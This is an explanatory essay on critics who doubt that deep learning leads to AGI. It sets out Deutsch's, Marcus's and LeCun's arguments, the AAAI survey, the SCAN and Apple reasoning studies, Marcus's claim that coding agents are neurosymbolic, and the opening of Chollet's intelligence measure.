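# Critics of deep learning as a route to AGI: Deutsch, Marcus and the fixed-goal objection

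## What the critics deny, and how many researchers agree

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights to reduce a measured error or raise a measured reward. It has produced the most capable AI systems so far, including the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Many people at the companies that build language models expect deep learning to lead to AGI, but some well-known scientists and philosophers deny that it can.

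The critics object to deep learning for different reasons. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, holds that prediction, however accurate, does not create explanations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds that neural networks fail on cases unlike those in their training data. The fixed-goal objection holds that a program trained to meet a predetermined criterion cannot be generally intelligent, because a general intelligence must be able to revise all its goals. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes nearly the opposite objection, that language models have no goal.

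### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a very large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. Roughly, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, which start out random and change during training. A training program measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all the changes at once and moves on to the next batch.

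Most of this training is pretraining, in which the examples are ordinary text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The quantity that training lowers is the next-token loss:

L(θ) = Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and xₜ is the token at position t. The expression p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, given only the earlier tokens. The sign Σₜ means that the terms for every position are added up. Taking minus the logarithm makes the penalty larger when the probability is lower. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The formula treats true and false sentences in the training text alike, as targets to predict. The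 two sides dispute, among other things, whether a network can make the total penalty very low without acquiring real knowledge of the world.

Pretraining yields a system that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and is adjusted to obtain more of it. The quantity that training raises is the expected total reward:

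J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

The weights are again θ. Each r is the reward at one step of an attempt, and n is the number of steps. E is the average over all the attempts the network might make with those weights, with each attempt counted in proportion to its probability. A language model usually writes one token per step, and most of the rewards are zero until the attempt ends. The final reward may come from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right.

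Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so a conversation with a user changes the text the model works from but not the weights. The developers chose both L and J before training began, and each is a training objective in the sense that matters for the fixed-goal objection. A training objective differs from the learned goal, which is whatever outcome the trained system tends to bring about, and from the assigned goal, which is the task a user types in.

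### The claim in dispute

The critics deny the claim that more training of this kind, with more computing power and data, will yield AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its human authors checked, calls this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. The best evidence for the claim is the scaling laws that researchers at OpenAI described in 2020. As computing power, data and the number of weights grow, the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve, which has held over several orders of magnitude.

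Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year. Each year, the computing power that a given sum buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. They do not claim that the trend must last, and they think the present paradigm could run into its limits by the end of the decade.

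Sarma and colleagues treat Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a typical defender. He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects progress to come from a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help build their successors. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and others make similar arguments. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in an interview reported by R&D World that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities.

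One can accept that the loss will keep falling and still doubt that a low loss amounts to general intelligence. Another, more practical worry is that training data will run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Defenders answer that models can train on synthetic text and on the results of their own attempts at tasks, as reinforcement learning already allows.

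The claim has also become broader. In 2022 a DeepMind team wrote of obtaining a widely capable agent by scaling data, compute and parameters. The version that Sarma and colleagues set out for 2026 also includes tools, document retrieval, written step-by-step reasoning and "incremental architectural improvements". This makes the claim harder to refute, since its defenders may already have included the component that a critic says is missing.

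### Four strengths of denial

The mildest critics deny only that scaling up language models is enough by itself. *Position* (2026) takes this view and argues for agentic systems, in which models plan, use tools and divide up work over many steps. It accepts that scaling is effective, but argues that each further increase brings a smaller gain, and that a system built around models will get further than one bigger model. This view is close to the defenders' because their claim has become so broad. Amodei's loop, for example, also needs models that act over many steps.

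Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and says that language models are the wrong base for human-level AI. In his view, a system that generates text token by token lacks a world model, sensory experience and the ability to plan, and no amount of scaling will supply them. But he defends deep learning, and his proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is itself a neural network. It would learn from observation to predict abstract representations of the world instead of tokens. In 2024 he thought that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer.

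Marcus doubts deep learning itself. He would keep neural networks as one component, but he thinks a mind has different parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. He wants modular and hybrid systems, in particular neurosymbolic ones, which combine networks with explicit symbols, rules or program execution. Deutsch also doubts deep learning itself, but for a different reason. He thinks it cannot create explanatory knowledge, his term for accounts of what exists and why things happen, and that adding symbols would not give it that ability.

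The most sweeping denial is that no computer program can achieve AGI. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematical insight is not a computation of any kind. Deutsch rejects this. He argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, so a program for AGI must exist, but nobody knows how to write it.

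Each of these denials implies the milder ones. If no program can be generally intelligent, then no neural network can be, including a language model. A language model that reached AGI through scaling alone would therefore refute LeCun, Marcus, Deutsch and Penrose, as well as *Position*. If LeCun's architecture succeeded, it would refute Marcus, Deutsch and Penrose, but not *Position*. A successful hybrid of networks and symbols would refute Deutsch and Penrose and support Marcus. The milder denials, however, don't imply the stronger ones. A language model's failure on a simple puzzle may be evidence for the mildest denial, but it is very weak evidence about what a different network could do, let alone about computation in general. Critics often cite the same failures to support conclusions of very different strength.

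### Which AGI

The dispute also depends on what would count. Sarma and colleagues collect the definitions in use, of which these are the most relevant:

| Definition | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence, in an early form | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person |
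| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as the best professionals, including learning new skills |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals in many domains without people specifying the methods |

The choice of definition makes a large difference. On the cognitive-equivalence measure of Dan Hendrycks and others, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with severe weakness in long-term memory. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but R&D World noted that he had in mind an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people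 at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar condition, was 2116, 69 years later.

A system could meet the economic definition without ever forming a goal of its own. Critics who press the fixed-goal objection consider this decisive, so they can accept every result in coding and mathematics and still deny that the system is general. Deutsch's standard is even further from the five definitions in the table, none of which expressly requires a system to create explanations.

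In February 2026 *Nature* published the best-known argument that the matter is settled, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a group of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, answer yes. They define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", meaning ability in many domains and strong performance within them. They base the standard for "sufficient" on undisputed cases of general intelligence, above all human beings. It requires neither perfection, which no person has, nor superintelligence. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, as in Turing's test. The second is expert work, which includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative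 reasoning. The third, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve either. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models have passed the first two tiers, and that we require no more than this of one another.

The case for the superhuman tier has since become stronger. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that led to a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and to hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Some other items on their list are only candidate results. So a critic who accepts the commentary's definition has little left to dispute, and most of the replies attack either the definition or the method of judging by performance.

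In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in the same journal, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to the way the commentary compares the outputs of people and language models as if both were black boxes. He argues that only the human mind is one. We do not fully understand how it produces behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Because that principle is enough to explain what the models do, he sees no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He does not say that AGI is impossible, but he says that establishing it would require evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

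No program whose workings we knew could pass this test, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. Vannacci therefore ends up close to Penrose's position, but without an argument of Penrose's kind. The test would also imply that human beings were not intelligent if neuroscience ever explained the brain completely. And the loss function explains less than he supposes. It shaped the weights, but knowing it doesn't tell us what computation the finished weights perform, much as natural selection explains why brains exist but not how anyone does long division.

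Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a better point about the evidence. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that resembles the product of thought, so it is circular to treat that resemblance as proof of thought. This objection is strong against evidence from Turing-style conversation but much weaker against evidence from expert work, because code either runs or does not. Salvaggio partly concedes this. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the *Nature* article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

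Another way out is to drop the word "intelligence" altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that it has no stable definition and that researchers should measure generality instead. They start with a model's average success over all tasks, weighted by how often each task occurs in the environment of interest. But two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so Dhar and colleagues also measure how success falls off as tasks get harder. The two camps disagree over something similar in present systems, which do some very difficult things but still make mistakes that a child would not. Someone must still decide which tasks belong in the environment, though, and a critic and a defender will not pick the same ones.

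### The AAAI survey

For the opinion of the field, critics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2025) published this survey of its community in March 2025, in a report by its presidential panel of 24 researchers on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

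The survey had 475 respondents. About 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research environment, so the people who train the largest models were probably a small minority. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76 per cent is probably a share of those who answered on AGI, not of all 475. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on embodied AI, and the panel warned of self-selection in the latter case.

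The wording of the survey question matters more than the sample. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the finding as one about language models, but the question covers current approaches in general. It also groups together people who agree on little else. Penrose could tick "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks that language models need better tools. The answers on reasoning hint at where many of them stand. In those, 61.8 per cent estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, which is closer to Marcus's position than to LeCun's. These answers don't show whether the respondents share Deutsch's reasons.

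The survey is also old for this subject. Its respondents answered before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and before most of the growth in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It is hard to guess whether they would have counted that growth as scaling a current approach or as a new approach. Nobody seems to have repeated the question about method with a comparable group in 2026. Researchers who survey the field mostly ask for dates, which don't show what method respondents expect to work. A respondent who answers 2047 may expect scaling to work slowly, or somebody to invent a different method by then.

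## Gary Marcus's argument that networks generalise poorly beyond their training data

Gary Marcus, now professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since the 1990s for the symbolic techniques that many of the AAAI respondents also thought necessary. He objects that neural networks are bad at out-of-distribution generalisation, which means giving right answers on cases that differ systematically from the training examples. He thinks people can handle such cases because the mind also uses rules, which apply even to unfamiliar cases that fit them.

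The argument goes back to a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice", without practising it. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this ability, which they called systematicity, comes from combining parts according to rules, and that neural networks lack it because they only associate patterns with one another. They concluded that such networks were not plausible models of the mind. Some critics replied that human thought is less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and others that more elaborate networks could be systematic after all. Marcus, a psychologist, joined this dispute over how the human mind works.

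### Copying binary numbers

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, which first appeared in 2001, gave the argument a form precise enough to test. He took a very simple rule, identity or f(x) = x, under which the output is a copy of the input. His network has four input units and four output units, one for each digit of a binary number, with a few hidden units in between. Suppose that it trains on these examples:

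| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

All four numbers are even, so their last binary digit is 0. Marcus then presents 1111, the binary form of 15. The people he had asked answered 1111, but his networks generally answered 1110, which is 14.

The reason lies in backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to change the weights. After each example, the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j changes by

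Δwᵢⱼ = η · δⱼ · aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of the sending unit, η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, and δⱼ is an error signal for the receiving unit. For an output unit, δⱼ depends on the gap between its own output and its own target. In the example, the last input unit is always at 0, so aᵢ is 0 and the weights leading out of it never change. The last output unit always has a target of 0, so training pushes it towards giving 0 whatever the input. The other three output units learn to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the last one, because their targets don't appear in its equation. The output units share the same hidden units, but Marcus points out that each must still learn its own connections from them.

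A rule over variables, by contrast, applies to any value, including values never used before. In a computer program, the instruction to copy x treats every digit the same way, whatever number x stands for, so the program can copy 1111 without having processed an odd number before.

Marcus also tested whether the network failed only because one of its units had never been active. He trained another network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He then trained the same network to copy numbers when an extra input unit signalled it to, but used only numbers in which one particular digit was 0. The unit for that digit had often been active during the inverting task, but the network still failed to copy 1111.

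Marcus concedes that the network's answer is mathematically sound, because the last digit is never 1 in the training examples and 1110 fits them as well as 1111 does. He objects that people often generalise the other way, and from very little evidence. In one of his experiments, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to strings of syllables that followed a pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". Afterwards they looked longer towards a speaker playing "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than towards one playing "wo fe wo", although every syllable was new to them.

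Marcus claims only that backpropagation will not find the right weights in the four-digit network from even numbers alone. He rejects the broader claim that networks can't learn rules. With suitable weights, the four-digit network would copy every number, and a network that represents a whole number by the activity of a single unit can do the same with one weight of 1.0. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) makes a similar point about identity in general: whether a learning algorithm extends it to new items depends on how the items are encoded and how training proceeds. According to *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019), later researchers treated the even-and-odd problem as one of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over another.

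This matters for present systems because their designs have different biases. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, applies the same weights to the token at every position, so what it learns about a 1 in one position can carry over to a 1 in another. Marcus's network couldn't do this. How a transformer will handle unfamiliar material can't be predicted from his equations, so researchers have to test it experimentally.

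### Learning to "jump twice"

The best-known test uses SCAN, a miniature language that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", and must write out the sequence of actions it stands for. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent network, a design that reads one word at a time and was then standard in machine translation.

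The best configuration got 99.8 per cent of commands right when tested on a random fifth that had been held back from training. A network trained on only 4 per cent of all the commands still scored about 93 per cent. The test commands were new combinations, so the networks were not simply repeating what they had memorised.

Lake and Baroni then made the test commands differ systematically from the training commands. In one experiment, they trained the networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8 per cent. In another, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, together with every kind of combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The best score on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2 per cent. But when Lake and Baroni treated "turn left" in the same way, the best score was 90.3 per cent. The action of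 turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so it had appeared in many training sequences, whereas the action of jumping had appeared only alone. The jumping case is much like that of the output unit that had only ever had one target.

The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words if they saw enough examples, whereas a system that had the rule would need no examples of such combinations. With eight different combinations in the training set they got 38.3 per cent of the others right, with 16 they got 77.8 per cent, and with 32 they got 88.4 per cent. Even the success with "turn left" was odd, since one network could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

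*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni partly concede a similar point about "jump". Nothing in the training set shows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, but a person would know this from outside the experiment. Similarly, a person who sees the four columns of digits in Marcus's binary numbers assumes that all the columns work alike, but the network has no grounds for that assumption.

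Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a network the kind of experience that the earlier ones had lacked, and this time the network generalised well. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning tasks so as to get better at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 tasks, each with its own invented language and randomly generated rules. The network received a few worked examples and some new phrases to interpret, but never the rules themselves. For the test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network had to work out an unfamiliar language from the examples it was given.

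They gave the same test to 25 people, whose answers followed the rules exactly in 80.7 per cent of cases. The network's sampled answers did so in 82.4 per cent, and in its most systematic run its best answers were all correct. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into one symbol when the word was really an instruction to repeat or reorder. They then trained a transformer for SCAN by a simpler version of the method, which kept swapping the meanings of words. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the earlier recurrent networks for comparison:

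| SCAN test | Recurrent networks, best result | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new commands | 99.8 | 100 | 99.98 |
| "Jump" in new combinations | 1.2 | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8 | – | 0 |

Nobody had built symbols or rules into this network. If Fodor and Pylyshyn meant that an ordinary neural network cannot combine words systematically, the middle row shows they were wrong. The same design failed almost completely without the special training, so the transformer's shared weights were not enough by themselves.

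The bottom row fits Marcus's view. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the individual phrases are unlike anything in the examples, but fails when the task is of a new kind. The training data still limits what the network can do, but the limit is now on kinds of task. Lake and Baroni add that the network has no mechanism for producing an output symbol it has never used, which is the problem Marcus described with untrained output units, though they suggest a way to add such a mechanism.

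Lake and Baroni's result also gives a reason to expect language models to generalise better than the networks of 2017. Ordinary text often introduces an unfamiliar name or term and then uses it, so pretraining may give a language model some of this practice without anyone having planned it. Their preliminary experiments with GPT-4 did not settle the matter, and they called systematicity a challenge for such models, or at least an open question.

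### What Marcus predicted

Marcus had by then turned his claim about psychology into one about AGI. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten limits, including the need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations, trouble with hierarchical structure, and no inherent way to tell causes from correlations. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Marcus traced many of these limits to the copying problem, which adding hidden units or layers had not solved. He gave this problem as his main reason for thinking that AGI needs other methods besides deep learning.

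Marcus drew his evidence from systems of the time. A program that had learned to play the video game Breakout failed when experimenters moved the paddle to a slightly different height. Sixteen reading systems correctly answered an average of 75 per cent of questions about short passages, but only 36 per cent after researchers inserted a distracting sentence. Marcus proposed hybrids in which deep learning would do the perceptual classification it is good at and symbolic programs would handle inference and abstraction. He also thought progress might come quickly if systems could set their own goals, as children do at play, which is close to the fixed-goal objection.

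In the paper, Marcus predicted that deep learning would not reach AGI on its own and suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall", but he gave no date. He expected it to remain one tool among several and did not claim there that networks would stop improving.

Some of Marcus's more specific judgements now look wrong. He thought deep learning had little to offer for common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Language models now answer such questions routinely. He also called deep learning a "square peg slammed into a round hole" for open-ended language understanding, which has since become its most commercially successful application.

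Marcus had allowed that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. Developers have since trained models on a large share of all public text, so a question that would have been far outside the training data in 2018 may now be close to something in it. A model can therefore improve enormously without getting any better at handling problems unlike those it was trained on. This is Marcus's best defence of his claim given the success of language models, but it also makes the claim hard to test, since outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

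*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus's article for the magazine Nautilus, argued that the scaling laws are observed regularities, like the long-running trend in the power of computer chips, and might stop holding. It also argued that getting better at predicting words is not the same as getting better at comprehension. Marcus thought that scaling might already be near "a point of diminishing returns", and cited research in which larger models had improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued, "You are now dead". He also pointed to a competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

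In the essay, Marcus predicted neither how good the next model would be nor when progress would slow. GPT-4 arrived a year later and was much better than GPT-3. Looking back on the essay in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a blog post from early 2025, Marcus said he had been agnostic about how many leaps were still to come, and that GPT-4 had been the only across-the-board leap. He admitted he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web searches, might work. He also noted that nothing yet deserved the name GPT-5. Six months later, OpenAI released a model under that name. It scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the Hendrycks measure of cognitive equivalence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

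Marcus's argument about method was stronger. By 2025 the main gains were coming from reinforcement learning and from letting models write out their reasoning at length, so he could fairly say that enlarging the same kind of model had not been enough. He also counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly neurosymbolic, because its developers had used a rule-based reward to check some kinds of answer during training. This stretches the term, since the finished network does not contain the rule.

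Marcus told *Communications of the ACM* that the essay explained why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. Only building an AGI by scaling alone would disprove that claim. The essay's narrower suggestion, that returns were already diminishing in early 2022, was premature. Marcus replied in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them, and that he would raise the same concerns again.

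### Altered sums and longer puzzles

Researchers at Apple produced the two studies of language models that Marcus's supporters cite most often. For the earlier one, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 ways to make 50 test sets. Each set required the same reasoning, so a system that had grasped it should have scored about the same on all of them.

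Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on sets of maths problems with altered names and numbers, and the models' scores varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding steps to the problems lowered them further. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range for the altered ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals may have been in the training data. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, so this part of the evidence counts mainly against smaller models.

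Performance fell further in their other test, by up to 65 per cent, when they added a clause to each problem that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Showing the models several worked examples with similar distractions did not prevent the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically. Their own account of the cause allows a milder reading. Every number matters in ordinary school problems, so a model trained on thousands of them may come to treat every number as one to use. On this reading, the models learned a pattern that held in their training examples but not in general, as Marcus's network did when it saw only even numbers and treated the last digit as always 0.

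*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The paper used puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom.

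The models solved small puzzles, but past a certain size their performance collapsed. They also wrote less at that point, and on the easiest puzzles ordinary language models often did better than reasoning models. The result that best fits Marcus's argument came when the experimenters put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. Performance hardly improved, and the collapse came at about the same size. Critics suggested that supplying the Tower of Hanoi procedure could not help because the models had already memorised it. The experimenters then repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions, and got the same result.

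*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the models' failures to the format of the test. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, and writing them all out takes more than 160,000 tokens at even five tokens a move. Several models that were asked instead for a short program to print the solution wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The comment adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows almost automatically from the last, while a much shorter puzzle may need a search. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that some of the test's River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

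Including unsolvable puzzles was a plain mistake, but the models had also failed at much smaller versions of River Crossing. The output limit explains the failures on the tallest towers, but not why Checker Jumping went wrong so early. The comment calls its tests with short programs preliminary, and the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. The models of 2025 could evidently state a procedure much more reliably than they could follow it for hundreds of steps. Many people would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves, but a person who understands the procedure rarely goes wrong after only a few dozen.

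For the models of 2026, the mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list are better evidence than school problems or discs. A new proof cannot be in the training data, and if it is written in Lean, a computer has checked every step. A system that can produce such proofs is not confined to close copies of what it has seen. But a list of successes does not show how often the same model fails when an easy problem is changed slightly, and Marcus has complained about that kind of unreliability throughout. A model can be unreliable in this way and still produce new proofs, because it can search widely, fail many times and keep the one proof that passes the check.

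### Do coding agents vindicate Marcus?

Marcus's definition of a neurosymbolic system includes a model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi and runs it on a computer. In 2026 he applied the definition to coding agents, the most successful AI products of the time. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, connects a language model to ordinary software that lets the model read and edit files, run programs and respond to the results.

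After the source code of Claude Code leaked, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* described a 3,167-line component that he called its kernel. The component consists largely of fixed if-then rules, with 486 branch points, and he compared it to the symbolic AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. He also classed AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, and every language model that calls a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. In a post of 12 May 2026, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in Claude Code. He called it "still not AGI" but a "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

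In July 2025, a commenter on the forum Hacker News accused Marcus of retreating from his long-held claim that language models were the wrong approach to the weaker claim that they need tools. Another commenter quoted the 2018 paper in his defence, and the texts support him. He wrote in that paper's abstract that other techniques must supplement deep learning, and his 2022 essay, published months before ChatGPT appeared, already counted AlphaFold2 and the Go program AlphaGo as hybrids.

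Marcus's claim about why Claude Code works is much weaker. Defenders of deep learning can reply that the network learned to use the tools through pretraining and reinforcement learning, which taught it to decide which file to open, what code to write and what to try when a test fails. The surrounding software carries out these decisions and limits what the network can do. Measuring how much each part contributes would require testing older and newer models in the same software, and the same model in different software. Marcus reports no such comparison, and the length of the code doesn't show how much the software contributes.

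The division of labour also differs from the one Marcus proposed in 2018, which used networks for perception and symbolic programs for inference and abstraction. In a coding agent, the network does most of the inference and abstraction, including writing new symbolic programs, while conventional software does the exact but routine work. Part of his original point still holds, though. When the agent needs a result that applies to every value of x, it writes and runs a program that treats all values alike, as the network in the copying example did not.

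A broad definition of "neurosymbolic" makes it easy for Marcus to claim vindication. A reader commented under his post that developers had surrounded language models with symbolic code almost from the start, for instance to search GPT-3's output for forbidden words. If that counts, nearly every AI product is a hybrid. Defenders of deep learning now include tools in their own claim too, so both camps can count Claude Code as a success, and it isn't evidence for one over the other.

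A direct comparison with neural networks would make a better case for symbols. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites one by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, in which a hybrid planner used nearly a hundred times less energy than a neural system. He thinks the result confirms the Apple study of puzzles. He admits, though, that the planner was built for one purpose, and specialised programs have often beaten general ones at the tasks they were designed for.

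### What would count against him

Marcus has defended two claims that are easily confused. The first is that general intelligence needs operations over variables. The second is that engineers must build these operations in, because a network will not learn them from data. *The Algebraic Mind* says that a network with the right weights for copying implements an algebraic rule. If researchers found such rules in a language model that nobody had designed to have them, Marcus could say that the model had become the kind of symbol system he thought intelligence required, and his first claim would stand. His second claim would fail, because the model would have learned the rules through ordinary training.

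That claim would also fail if a language model without a code interpreter, search program or other symbolic tool reliably solved problems unlike any in its training data. The model would have to stay accurate when experimenters changed the numbers, added irrelevant facts or made the solution much longer, and the experimenters would have to know what was in the training data. Lake and Baroni's transformer met this standard for new combinations of words but failed completely on longer sequences.

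In 2018 Marcus also proposed practical challenges, such as watching an arbitrary video and answering open questions about it, applying what was learned in one game to another that looks entirely different, and directing a robot that builds tents and flat-pack furniture from instructions. If a system with symbolic tools met them all, he would presumably credit its hybrid design, so only a purely neural system could prove him wrong by meeting them. Developers have little reason to build one, because tools improve their products.

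Most recently, on 27 May 2026, Marcus (2026) denied that he sees the laboratories' use of tools and surrounding software as a failure on their part. He called the trend "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. The statement predates the models of autumn 2026. But he does not think hybrids are enough for AGI. In his post on Claude Code, he calls neurosymbolic AI a starting point and says systems still need explicit knowledge, better reasoning and world models (which LeCun also wants).

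## François Chollet's argument that skill is not intelligence, and the ARC tests

Marcus judges networks by how they handle unfamiliar cases. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed judging them by how much knowledge and practice they need first. He objected that researchers mostly compare the skill of programs and people at particular tasks, such as board games. He thinks skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a program or by supplying unlimited training data.

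Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't show the same general ability. Its programmers had that ability, and the program may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet concludes that the only skill that shows a machine is intelligent is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

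### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

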